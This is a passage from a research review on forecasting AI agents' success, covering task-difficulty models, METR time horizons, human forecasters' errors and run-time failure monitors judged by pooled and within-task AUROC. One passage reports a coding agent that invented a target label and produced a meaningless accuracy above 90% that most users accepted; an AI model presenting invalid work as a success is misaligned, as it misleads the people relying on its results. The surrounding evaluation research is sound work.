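Krsteski and Meyer therefore used a stricter test, which was whether the predicted difficulties ranked the tasks within each benchmark correctly. Their assessor combined embeddings and properties of the task description with a measure of uncertainty. For that measure, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write out its reasoning about the task, then calculated how uncertain five small language models' predictions of each next word were. The rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty (0 is no relation and 1 is a perfect match) was 0.40 when the training data included other tasks from the same benchmark, and 0.23 when they did not. Using only the length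 of the description gave correlations of about 0.09 and 0.10, respectively.

In a slightly different version of the test that is easier to interpret, the assessor tried to pick the harder of two tasks from one benchmark. It was right 68% of the time if it had trained on that benchmark and 60% if it had not, where guessing would give 50%. *Messier* (2026), which introduced the data, reports rank correlations of 0.26 to 0.30 on familiar benchmarks using only embeddings. These results are weak for deciding which individual jobs a person should take, but they may be good enough to sort a long queue, particularly as the predictions used about 25 times fewer tokens than ten trial runs of each task would.

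Some forecasting error may be impossible to remove. Agents solved one SWE-bench Verified task only 9% of the time, although the assessor had predicted roughly average difficulty. An OpenAI audit had found that the task's description left out information the agent needed. A customer's bug report can also leave out necessary information, and a forecaster that reads only the report may well not detect the omission.

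### Human time as a single predictor

METR uses a much simpler predictor, which is how long the task takes a skilled person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed professionals on most of 170 tasks that ranged from a few seconds to many hours. The logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in the models' average success rates. For each agent, they fitted

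probability of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t))),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon (the length of task at which it succeeds half the time), and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. This is close to the Rasch model, except that difficulty comes from a stopwatch instead of from other agents' results.

Kwa and colleagues found that agents' 80% horizon, the task length at which they succeed 80% of the time, was four to six times shorter than their 50% horizon. If an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon five times shorter, the formula gives it an 80% chance of success on a 24-minute task, 50% on a two-hour task and 20% on a ten-hour task.

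These forecasts can be right on average and still predict little about a particular task. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, so the formula gives roughly even odds for tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. But GPT-5 always solved about a third of those tasks, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Forecasting 50% for every task gives a Brier score of 0.25, while a forecaster who knew each task's true success rate would score at most 0.08 (lower is better).

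The human times are uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of its researchers' guesses at a task's length fall within a factor of four of the true value. On a task guessed to take two hours, the agent in the example above could easily have a true chance of success anywhere from 23% to 77%.

The forecast also depends on whose completion time the operator uses. On a set of METR's own software issues, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code, and the agents' success rates were in line with the contractors' times. If a company's own engineer says a job would take an hour, the formula gives the example agent a 64% chance of success. If a contractor would need 5 to 18 hours for that job, the better forecast is between 13% and 31%. Agents also did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those in a changing environment, than on cleaner tasks of the same length.

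Difficulty for AI also doesn't rise as smoothly with human time as METR's formula assumes. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a flexible curve. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then climbed steadily. A forecaster using the original formula would therefore rate a 30-minute task as harder than a 3-minute one, even though the two are almost equally hard for the agent.

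For the strongest agents, the horizon has become hard to measure. METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in early 2026, but Cotra (2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The interval is wide because the test set had few very long tasks, and many of the human completion times for those tasks were guesses. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the estimate dropped to about 7 hours. By May 2026, METR's website warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that a systematic error in the human completion times as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

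METR's November 2026 capability update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The time a human needs probably predicts failure less well on work like this, which depends on judgment and has no automatic test, than on the coding tasks behind the formula.

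### Asking a language model directly

A language model can forecast an agent's success without records of past results or measurements of how long humans take. These forecasts have been mediocre so far. Kaddour and colleagues got AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.64 on SWE-bench Pro when forecasting before the run. Ge and colleagues got 0.718 from problem statements on the same benchmark, but their figure mixes many agents and starts from a baseline of 0.656, so the comparison doesn't establish that training an assessor is worth the effort.

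Newer models can predict at least some technical outcomes fairly well. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) gave five models a machine learning problem, some working code with its score, and a proposed change to the code. The models predicted the new score before anyone ran the changed code. One change, adding a second classifier and averaging its predictions with the first one's, cut the error measure from 0.432 to 0.361. Language models proposed all the changes, and the experimenters asked for half of them to make the score worse so that the results would go in both directions.

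Across 269 changes, Claude Opus 5.5's predictions shared about half their variation with the actual results (R² = 0.49), and it got the direction right 82% of the time. GPT-6 Astra had an R² of 0.38 and got 76% of the directions right, while the weakest model, Kimi K3, had an R² of 0.13 and got 69% right. All five models underestimated large effects. Claude predicted better when it reasoned for longer; at the lowest reasoning setting, its R² was 0.35. The models didn't favor their own proposals.

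However, accuracy varied widely between problems. Claude's R² was 0.94 for classifying toxic comments and 0.39 for identifying dog breeds, and GPT-6 Astra's ranged from 0.02 to 0.81. An operator who has checked a model's forecasts on one kind of problem therefore can't assume they will be as accurate on another.

Bansal and colleagues also left out changes whose runs failed, so their results concern only whether an approach works once somebody has carried it out. The operator's question is broader, because agents also fail by never getting a good approach running.

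### New kinds of task and newly released agents

An assessor in regular use will have to forecast results on tasks unlike its training data and for agents that did not exist when it was built. New tasks appear to be the harder problem. When Ge and colleagues trained assessors on three benchmarks and tested them on a fourth, AUROCs were 0.67 to 0.70 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.72 to 0.74 on GSO, compared with the 0.91 that was possible with known task difficulties. The baseline on SWE-bench Pro also fell, from 0.66 to 0.57, so part of the loss may come from misjudging how good each agent would be on the new benchmark rather than which tasks were hard. Krsteski and Meyer's test avoids this ambiguity, but the rank correlation there still fell by almost half.

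Ge and colleagues forecast how new agents would perform by treating an agent's ability as the sum of two parts, one for the language model and one for the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. On SWE-bench Verified, their forecasts for unseen combinations of model and scaffold had an AUROC of 0.930, against 0.852 for a baseline that used each task's average success rate. However, other agents had already attempted those tasks, and the model and scaffold had each appeared in the training data, though not together. The method can't forecast anything for a newly released model until somebody has tested it.

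That testing need not be extensive. *100 instances is all you need* proposed running each new model on a small set of reference questions and giving its pattern of right and wrong answers to a general assessor trained on earlier models' results. On familiar kinds of question, this worked about as well as an assessor trained on the new model's full results, and randomly chosen reference questions worked as well as carefully selected ones. On unfamiliar kinds, all the assessors did considerably worse. The newest models in that study were early versions of GPT-4, but Ge and colleagues found something similar for coding agents. Their initial guess at a new combination's ability was as accurate as an estimate from about ten random test tasks, and after about 40 tasks the initial guess no longer made a difference.

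The Rasch model may explain why a new agent is easier to accommodate. If an update raises the agent's ability by one unit, a task with an old forecast of 42% now has a 66% chance of success. An operator who kept the old estimate and a 50% threshold would send many tasks to people unnecessarily. The order of the tasks stays the same, so correcting the ability estimate corrects every forecast. The estimate has to be corrected often. Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons doubled about every seven months, and for the agent in the earlier example, one doubling would raise a 50% chance of success to about 64%.

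Forecasting one agent's failures from another's record depends on the same tasks being hard for both, which is only partly true. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) compared two open models on the same 500 coding tasks and found that their success rates had a correlation of 0.86. They then used one model's record to decide where another should spend a limited budget. This worked well between those two models. On a different collection of tasks, using a record from a less similar setting led to 46 solved tasks, compared with 52 when they started with no information.

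## How well do people forecast an agent's success?

People who give an agent a task have usually made a forecast already, if only by deciding that it can probably do the task. They may have some advantage over an assessor, since they know what the task is for and have often done similar work. But *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* treats predicting where a system will succeed as a different problem from doing the task, and a good programmer may be bad at guessing which bugs an agent can fix.

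### Generalizing from a few answers

An operator who has seen an agent succeed or fail at some tasks has to guess how it will do on others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied such guesses about language models. Online participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. Participants made 18,972 of these judgments, on questions from 79 tasks ranging from law to logic puzzles.

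For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one didn't change people's estimate of whether it would get the other right. When people did change their estimate, they could be badly wrong. For example, people who saw a correct answer to an economics problem became more confident that the model could do basic arithmetic, but Llama-2 70B got that economics problem right and the arithmetic wrong.

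Mistakes like this can make a more capable model perform worse in practice. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. The second model is right wherever the first is. But a user who concludes that it can do all mathematics will also give it single-variable problems, and may get a larger share of wrong answers than a user who gives the first model only arithmetic.

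To look for this effect in real models, Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model on the survey to estimate what a person would believe after seeing one answer. They scored each belief b with

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where y is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, then scaled the average to lie between 0 and 1. A higher α makes misplaced trust more costly, and corresponds to a user who hands over a question only if b is at least α/(1 + α). At a threshold of 50%, GPT-4 had the best score of eight models, 0.569. At 99% it had the worst, 0.379, and the much weaker Alpaca 7B had the best, 0.392.

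The reversal is real but small. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt a model on the questions it gets wrong. The scores imply that the simulated users gave GPT-4 roughly a 62% chance of answering those questions correctly, and Alpaca 61%. The scaling also removes any credit GPT-4 would get for making fewer mistakes. The result is good evidence that people couldn't tell where GPT-4 would fail, but weak evidence that cautious users would be better off with Alpaca. Each belief was also based on seeing a single answer, while regular users see many more.

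### Using human difficulty as a guide

Someone who doesn't know an agent's track record may predict its success from how hard the task would be for a person. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., 2024) tested this intuition on 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The test questions covered addition, anagrams, geography, science and practical jobs such as rearranging a schedule. A survey of mostly non-expert participants put the questions on a common scale of expected difficulty.

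The models got worse as expected difficulty rose, so the intuition has some value. But they also failed on easy questions. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy at the lowest difficulty level, and GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. Apart from some science questions for GPT-4, a user could have relied on the models for hardly any range of easy questions without checking the answers.

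People keep using human difficulty to predict an AI's success even when the two are unrelated. In *Human Learning about AI* (2024), ChatGPT's results on a set of math tasks had no correlation with how hard people found the tasks. Participants still relied heavily on human difficulty to predict its results, and kept doing so after seeing many outcomes. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people also expected an AI agent's different abilities to rise and fall together, even after seeing evidence that they didn't. The Rasch model similarly assumes a single ability, but software can at least estimate that ability from thousands of results.

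An experiment by Kandul et al. (2023) comes closer to testing forecasts of an agent's success. Participants predicted whether a spaceship in a lunar lander game would land successfully when either a person or an AI was controlling it. Their predictions were less accurate for the AI than for people, and they underestimated the gap.

It isn't clear how much of this holds for current models. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of examples of similar failures in o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models, but hand-picked examples can't show how often such failures happen, and those models are now old too. METR found that GPT-5 always solved some tasks that take people about two hours and always failed others, which suggests that a task's difficulty for humans still leaves much of a model's success unexplained. People may also be adapting. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User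 Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants bid to use an AI tool after it had made errors on either easy or hard tasks. The difficulty of those tasks mostly affected the bids of people who rarely followed AI-related content.

### Forecasts for agents at work

In *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025) describe their team's trial of Devin, an autonomous coding agent, at the company Answer.AI. The first two tasks went well, including one that moved data from a Notion database into a Google spreadsheet. But of 20 tasks in total, 14 failed, three succeeded and three were inconclusive. Tasks that resembled the early successes failed, and the team couldn't find a pattern they could have used to predict which tasks would work. In one case, Devin spent more than a day trying to set up several applications in a way that the hosting service didn't support.

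The testers did not write down forecasts in advance, so this is an impression rather than a measurement. All three successes were new projects or research, and none involved existing code. This is weak evidence of a pattern, because three successes spread at random among the 20 tasks would have about a one in seven chance of falling that way. The base rate was more informative, since someone who predicted failure every time would have been right on 14 of the 17 tasks with a clear result.

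In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) collected forecasts in advance. Sixteen developers, with 246 tasks between them, estimated how long each of their own tasks would take with and without AI. The experimenters then decided at random whether to allow AI for each task.

| Source | Change in completion time with AI |
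|---|---|
| Developers' forecasts before the tasks | 24% shorter |
| Developers' estimates after the study | 20% shorter |
| Forecasts by 34 economists | 39% shorter |
| Forecasts by 54 machine learning experts | 38% shorter |
| Measured result | 19% longer |

The developers could tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with actual times when they could use AI and 0.59 when they couldn't. But they misjudged how much the AI would help. Time saved is a different outcome from success, but the two are related, because the developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and lost time reviewing and repairing code. Using AI was optional on the tasks where it was allowed, so Becker and colleagues think the developers' optimism contributed to the slowdown by leading them to use AI where it didn't help.

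In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) found some evidence that newer tools saved time. Developers from the first study took 18% less time with AI (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these results unreliable and suspects the true savings were larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. The study is therefore missing many of the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most, so we can't use it to check whether those expectations were right.

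Developers may have some idea of where AI helps, judging by the tasks that did enter the study. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalyzed METR's data and estimated that AI cut completion time by 12% on tasks where developers had expected it to save at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. However, TFD gives no margin of error and chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it made the difference larger.

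### Slow updating

A person with poor initial beliefs could still become a good forecaster by watching results. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured how quickly this happens. In the study, 240 people worked with a simulated AI on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. The AI had a fixed accuracy for each kind of task. Across 7,200 trials, participants revised their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule prescribes.

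Suppose an operator believes that an agent succeeds at 80% of database tasks, as confidently as if they had seen it succeed in eight of ten runs. They then watch ten more runs, and the agent succeeds in four. An operator who follows Bayes' rule would lower their estimate to (8 + 4)/20, or 60%. One who moves only half as far would end up at 70%. If an estimate below 65% triggers oversight, the first operator would start checking the agent's database work and the second would not.

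Participants also carried beliefs about the AI's accuracy over from one kind of task to the next. Those who finished one task with an estimate 10 points higher began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher, although the AI's accuracy on the two was unrelated by design. These beliefs were the main influence on whether people accepted the AI's output or did the work themselves. Slow updating probably does more harm with real agents than in this experiment, since a new version can make a carefully learned success rate obsolete within months.

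### Misreading fluent output

Watching results helps only if people can tell success from failure. In a second survey by Zhou and colleagues, participants judged whether models' answers were correct, and they often accepted wrong ones. They could recognize hard questions, but they didn't reject more of the answers to them. Their judgments came close to being safe to rely on only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where answers are simple to check.

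The problem also affects professionals. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an experiment in which management consultants used GPT-4 on a task beyond its abilities. The share of correct recommendations fell by 19 percentage points, while the perceived quality of the work rose.

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals a coding agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The instructions pointed out that the data didn't record who had left. Without guidance, the agent would invent a label from some of the variables and then predict it from the same variables, which gave a meaningless accuracy above 90%. Eleven of the 15 participants who submitted a trained model had this flaw in their work.

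The people who left more of the work to the agent got further with the task, but their solutions were more often invalid. Those who trusted the agent more felt more confident, but their work was no better. The study is small, and Ma and colleagues present it as a source of hypotheses. Still, it suggests how a person's record of an agent can go wrong. Someone who accepts a flawed notebook will remember that run as a success, and will be more optimistic about the next one. (Users who have to approve an agent's commands one by one face a similar problem, and fatigue may make it worse.)

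### People against models, and people together

No published study seems to compare people's and models' forecasts of the same agent runs. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) provides the nearest comparison, using forecasts of scientific advances. People and GPT-4o received the same evidence on 100 events, and people got 73.0% of the yes-or-no questions right, compared with 52.5% for the model. GPT-4o is several generations old, so this result is weak evidence of how people would compare with a current model.

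There also seem to be no pooled human forecasts or prediction markets on single agent tasks. Manifold's *By what percentage will using AI slowdown/speedup developers* let people bet on METR's follow-up, but only on the average effect across the study. Pooling has helped with models' forecasts. In *rTaste* (2026), AI research agents designed experiments and forecast the results. A second copy of the same model, which saw only the written plans, forecast about as well as the agent. The average of six models' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.179, compared with 0.192 for the agent and 0.240 for a base rate.

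Averaging forecasts removes errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that everyone shares. The economists and machine learning experts in Becker and colleagues' study were, on average, wrong even about the direction of the effect. A crowd that judges an agent's chances by how hard the task is for humans would probably also share an error that averaging can't remove.

### What feedback and track records can improve

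Feedback works best when the outcome is clear. The developers in Becker and colleagues' study never found out how long a task would have taken without AI, which may be why months of experience hardly changed their estimate. An operator who sees whether each patch passes its tests gets clearer feedback. Keeping a separate record for each kind of task would also help prevent success at one from inflating expectations for another. People may need to see success rates rather than just individual results, since participants in *Human Learning about AI* learned little from individual results. In that study, making the AI seem less human reduced overuse.

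People also do better when they inspect an agent's work more closely, but this takes time. The consultants who questioned and amended GPT-4's suggestions did better than those who copied them. Ma and colleagues' more expert participants broke the problem into parts and examined the agent's assumptions, but they finished less of the task in the time available.

Operators should also build these records from logs, because people misjudge how much they delegate. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), almost nobody said they would use AI to think of another word for "enjoy", but 54% did when given the chance. Ma and colleagues likewise found that participants' stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how much they left to the agent.

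## Can a forecaster watching a run tell that it is going wrong?

Once the agent has started a task, a forecaster can see its commands, error messages and failed tests, which differ from one attempt to the next. The forecaster could therefore notice that an attempt has gone wrong even when the agent is capable of the task.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured how an agent's chances change during a run. An agent running Qwen3.6-27B made eight attempts at each of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The researchers picked 47 failed attempts, rebuilt the agent's working environment as it had been after various steps, and had the agent carry on from there many times over. The share of these continuations that succeed is an estimate of

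V(hₜ) = P(success | hₜ),

where hₜ is everything that has happened up to step t. Every one of the 47 runs had a point after which V stayed below 15%, at 95% confidence. In some runs most of the loss came at a single step, and in others V declined gradually.

A run-time forecast should ideally equal V, but measuring V took an average of 331 continuations per run. That is impractical for any operator, so run-time predictors use signs of trouble that take less computation to detect.

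### What run-time predictors read

Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyEval*, built a predictor that converts the run so far into 517 numbers after every step.

| What the numbers describe | How many | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Activity so far | 37 | steps, edits, searches, test runs, length of messages |
| Latest step | 11 | type of action, whether it raised an error |
| Timing | 18 | steps since the last edit, test or error |
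| Working pattern | 32 | repeated commands, long stretches of reading without an edit |
| Errors and tests | 17 | kinds of error seen, whether fewer tests are failing |
| Text | 320 | wording of the task, the commands and their output |
| Correct solution | 82 | overlap between the files the agent touched and those in the real fix |

The last row depends on the correct solution, which nobody has for a new bug, but leaving that row out made little difference. The 115 numbers about behavior (the first five rows) mattered most. The predictor could reach a confident verdict early on 35% of runs with them and on 23% without them.

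*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the order of the agent's actions. The software labels every message with an activity, such as search, edit or execute, and counts how often each activity follows each of the others in past runs. It adds one to every count so that no sequence has a probability of zero. If there are 24 activities, and 60 of the 100 actions that followed a search were edits, the chance of an edit after a search is (60 + 1)/(100 + 24), or 49%. The chance of an activity that has never followed a search is 1/124, or 0.8%. The "surprise" of an action with probability p is −log₂ p, which is about 1 bit for the edit and 7 bits for the new activity. A set of decision trees then predicts failure from the average and largest surprise, how often the agent does each activity, how long its messages are and how many errors it gets.

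Other predictors don't need hand-made features. The monitor in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) is a language model with only 0.6 billion parameters that reads the task and the agent's last eight steps. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies a linear probe to the agent's hidden activations at the end of each action.

### How predictors learn from finished runs

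In the usual method, which *Dream2Discern* (2026) sets out formally, the researchers cut each recorded run short at various steps and label every partial run with the final outcome of the whole run. If y is 1 for failure and 0 for success, and the predictor gives a failure probability of p, training minimizes the average of

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)].

A long run produces more partial runs than a short one, so Shi and colleagues give each partial run less weight the longer the full run was. They also train separate predictors for success and failure, and halt a run when either one's confidence is high enough.

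The drawback of these labels is that they count every step of a failed run equally as a failure. If an agent ruins a run with a bad edit at step 30, the 29 sound steps before it also go into the training data as examples of failure. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) tries to avoid this by treating the first serious error that the agent never corrected as the point where the run went wrong.

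But finding that error is difficult. Shen and colleagues had four OpenAI models read the failed runs and name the first mistake. Of the 162 steps the models named, only seven were where the agent's chance of success dropped the most. Of the 95 distinct steps that the researchers tested directly, 64 had no measurable drop. A predictor trained on labels like these could learn to recognize steps that look like mistakes rather than steps that make the run fail.

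Wang and colleagues measure an agent's progress with tests instead of opinions, replaying its commands and recording how many of the bug's tests pass at each stage. They also pair a successful and a failed run of the same task at a similar stage, and train the monitor to score the successful one higher. Task difficulty doesn't distinguish the two runs, so the monitor has to learn something about the runs themselves.

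### Why checkpoints can't be percentages

Researchers often test a predictor at a fixed percentage of each run, which can reveal the outcome. If successful runs last 40 steps and failed runs last 80, a predictor tested a quarter of the way through is given 10 steps of each successful run and 20 of each failed one, so it can score perfectly by counting steps. This wouldn't work in live use, because nobody knows at step 10 whether the run will last 40 steps or 80.

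The leak is large in practice. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt Cho and colleagues' predictor and tested it on coding runs. Its AUROC was 0.630 at the 25% mark, but only 0.566 after a fixed number of turns that gave it about as much to read. The run's final length alone had an AUROC of 0.614.

Comparing a predictor's accuracy at fixed checkpoints can also mislead, because short runs end before the later checkpoints. A predictor may seem to improve between turn 5 and turn 20 only because the runs that last 20 turns are easier to judge. Scoring the same set of runs at every checkpoint avoids this problem.

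### The published accuracies

According to Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, the AUROCs reported for recent predictors are often between 0.85 and 0.94. Cho and colleagues report the top figure, 0.941, for customer service tasks at a telecom company, and 0.799 for coding runs by SWE-agent, a widely used scaffold.

Both scores are for complete runs, when it is too late to intervene. The coding score a quarter of the way through a run was 0.66. Cho and colleagues built a simple alarm, which fired on average about a third of the way through. It caught 95.5% of the failing coding runs, and 85.9% of the runs it flagged did fail. But 84.3% of all the runs failed, so flagging every run would have been almost as precise and would have caught every failure.

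Ruan and colleagues report high scores much earlier in a run. In TextCraft, a text game about crafting items, their probe had an AUROC of 0.86 after the first round of a Qwen-2.5-7B agent's run. In WebShop, a simulated online store, the probe's AUROC for a Qwen3-1.7B agent rose from 0.59 after one round to 0.90 after three. Predictors that saw only the agents' behavior were barely better than chance in the first round.

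Shi and colleagues measure accuracy differently. On SWE-bench Verified, their predictor halted 35% of runs early, and its prediction was correct for 95% of those. But they designed it to make benchmarks cheaper to run, and it was trained on other agents' attempts at the same tasks, so it could have learned which tasks agents usually fail.

### Two Django bugs

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues suspected that this was true of run-time predictors generally, and that the predictors' high scores came largely from identifying hard tasks. They illustrate the problem with two bugs in Django, a framework for building websites. An agent tried to fix each bug ten times, and succeeded nine times on bug 10914 and once on bug 10973.

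A predictor that uses no information from the run could give every attempt at bug 10914 a failure risk of 0.1 and every attempt at bug 10973 a risk of 0.9. The ten failures and ten successes in total make 100 pairs of one failure and one success. A pair earns one point if the failure has the higher risk and half a point if the risks are tied.

| Failed run | Successful run | Pairs | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
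| Bug 10973 | Bug 10914 | 9 × 9 = 81 | 81 |
| Bug 10914 | Bug 10973 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 |
| Bug 10914 | Bug 10914 | 1 × 9 = 9 | 4.5 |
| Bug 10973 | Bug 10973 | 9 × 1 = 9 | 4.5 |
| Total | | 100 | 90 |

The pooled AUROC is 0.900, close to the best published scores. Among runs on the same bug, the AUROC is 0.500, because the predictor's forecast depends only on how hard the bug is and is therefore the same for every run.

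In general,

A_pool = w A_within + (1 − w) A_cross,

where A_within is the AUROC over pairs from the same task and agent, A_cross is the AUROC over all other pairs, and w is the share of pairs that come from the same task and agent. If agent and task combination u has Fᵤ failures and Sᵤ successes, then

w = Σ FᵤSᵤ / (Σ Fᵤ × Σ Sᵤ).

For the two bugs, w is 18/100 and A_cross is 81/82 (0.988), so A_pool is 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90.

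With only two tasks, 18% of the pairs test whether the predictor can judge a run. With thousands of tasks, almost none do. These are the four collections of runs in the study:

| Collection | Models | Runs | Tasks | Same-task pairs (w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | three Llama-3 models | 80,036 | 3,591 | 0.025% |
| SWE-rebench | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 67,074 | 6,306 | 0.0034% |
| LiveClawBench | 17 models | 6,834 | 134 | 0.0088% |
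| Latent Programming Horizons | Laguna-XS.2, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 10,000 | 500 | 0.068% (Laguna) |

LiveClawBench covers assistant tasks in ten domains, and the other three benchmarks cover coding. If a monitor for the SWE-rebench runs went from guessing to perfectly separating successful and failed attempts at the same task, while its other comparisons stayed the same, its pooled AUROC would rise by less than 0.00002. Pooled AUROC is therefore nearly useless for finding out whether a monitor can judge a run.

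Task difficulty also matters so much because an agent gets the same result on many tasks every time it attempts them. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, the agent solved 77 of the 150 tasks in all eight attempts and 28 in none. Anyone who knew the agent's record could forecast the outcome of those 105 tasks without watching.

### What is left within a task

The table below shows both scores, as computed by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues. The first row is a "difficulty oracle", which forecasts each run from the agent's other attempts at the same task. The next five rows are predictors based on message lengths, errors, repetition, the variety of tools and the text of the run.

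| Predictor | Collection | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty oracle | SWE-agent | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| Run so far, 2 turns | SWE-agent | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| Run so far, 5 turns | SWE-agent | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| Run so far, 10 turns | SWE-agent | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| Run so far, 20 turns | SWE-agent | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Run so far, 2 to 20 turns | SWE-rebench | 0.660–0.672 | 0.494–0.501 |
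| Automata, 1 turn | SWE-agent | 0.565 | 0.507 |
| EarlyEval, before the start | SWE-rebench | up to 0.72 | 0.500 |
| EarlyEval, after 1 step | SWE-rebench | | 0.49–0.52 |
| EarlyEval, end of run | SWE-rebench | up to 0.77 | under 0.58 |

Watching helps on the SWE-agent runs, but slowly. After five turns, the predictor picks the failing run from a pair on the same task 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On the SWE-rebench runs, it still does no better than chance after 20 turns. The choice of features doesn't seem to explain the difference, since using the SWE-rebench features on the SWE-agent runs changed the scores by at most 0.035.

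An operator with a new task cannot use the oracle, because it needs earlier attempts at that task. A predictor that used only the text of the bug report and the name of the repository had a pooled AUROC of 0.598 on the SWE-agent runs and 0.616 on SWE-rebench. The predictors that used the run itself did better. They probably detected how hard the task was from the agent's struggles (and, for SWE-agent, which of the three models was running). If the agent is struggling because the task is too hard for it, the forecast is a good reason to call an engineer but a poor reason to restart the agent from scratch, since the next attempt will probably struggle too.

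When an agent has a record on a task, seeing the current run improves the forecast only a little. On LiveClawBench, forecasts based on the results of earlier attempts had a pooled AUROC of 0.894, and adding the complete current run raised it to 0.923.

The researchers also tested published predictors, which makes it less likely that the low scores came from poor predictors of their own. Their version of Automata matched the original on complete SWE-agent runs (0.806 against 0.799), but after one turn it was close to guessing within tasks. They also ran EarlyEval's released features on SWE-rebench, using tasks missing from the predictor's training data. This is harder than EarlyEval's intended use, but closer to an operator's situation. Even with the complete run as input, the predictor's within-task score was below 0.58. All the early scores were far below the score of about 0.84 at which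 stopping runs early became worthwhile in the researchers' replay experiment.

### Do hidden activations know more?

For the two models in the Latent Programming Horizons collection, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues could replay each run and read the model's activations after one, three, five and ten turns. They trained linear probes on four layers, and the average within-task AUROC was 0.513 for Laguna-XS.2 and 0.509 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The highest statistically significant result was 0.551.

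The probes found the wrong kind of information for predicting success. The activations encoded almost perfectly how long the run had been and which repository the agent was working on. A predictor given only three measures of the run's length so far beat the best Laguna probe on pooled AUROC at every checkpoint, but it scored just 0.502 to 0.503 within tasks, where 0.5 is chance.

Despite these results, the activations may still contain some information about the run. The study had 142 Laguna tasks with mixed outcomes, which was enough to rule out a within-task AUROC of about 0.554 or higher, but not one of 0.53. A linear probe might also miss information that a more complicated classifier could extract.

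Bulut (2026) reports a similar collapse for mathematical reasoning, rather than agents, in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*. A probe that read a model's activations after four tokens of its answer predicted whether the answer would be right with a pooled AUROC of 0.849. The model attempted each problem 256 times, and within the 22 problems that had enough of both right and wrong answers, the same probe scored 0.496.

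A probe that Bulut trained to ignore differences between problems did slightly better, reaching 0.556 after 32 tokens. Most of the signal came from three problems that the model rarely got wrong. On two of them, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model had answered without reasoning first. Some failures are therefore visible from the start, but such failures were uncommon.

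Ruan and colleagues' much higher scores are harder to interpret. They kept the training and test tasks separate, but their AUROCs are pooled across tasks, so a probe can still score well by recognizing that a new task looks hard. The WebShop result is the best evidence that their probe detected something in the run. If it had detected only the difficulty of the request, it should have done well after the first round, not just after the third. But difficulty may only become apparent once the agent has seen some search results. Their data include several attempts at every task, so a within-task score could show whether the probe detected more than difficulty.

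### Late failures and weak agents

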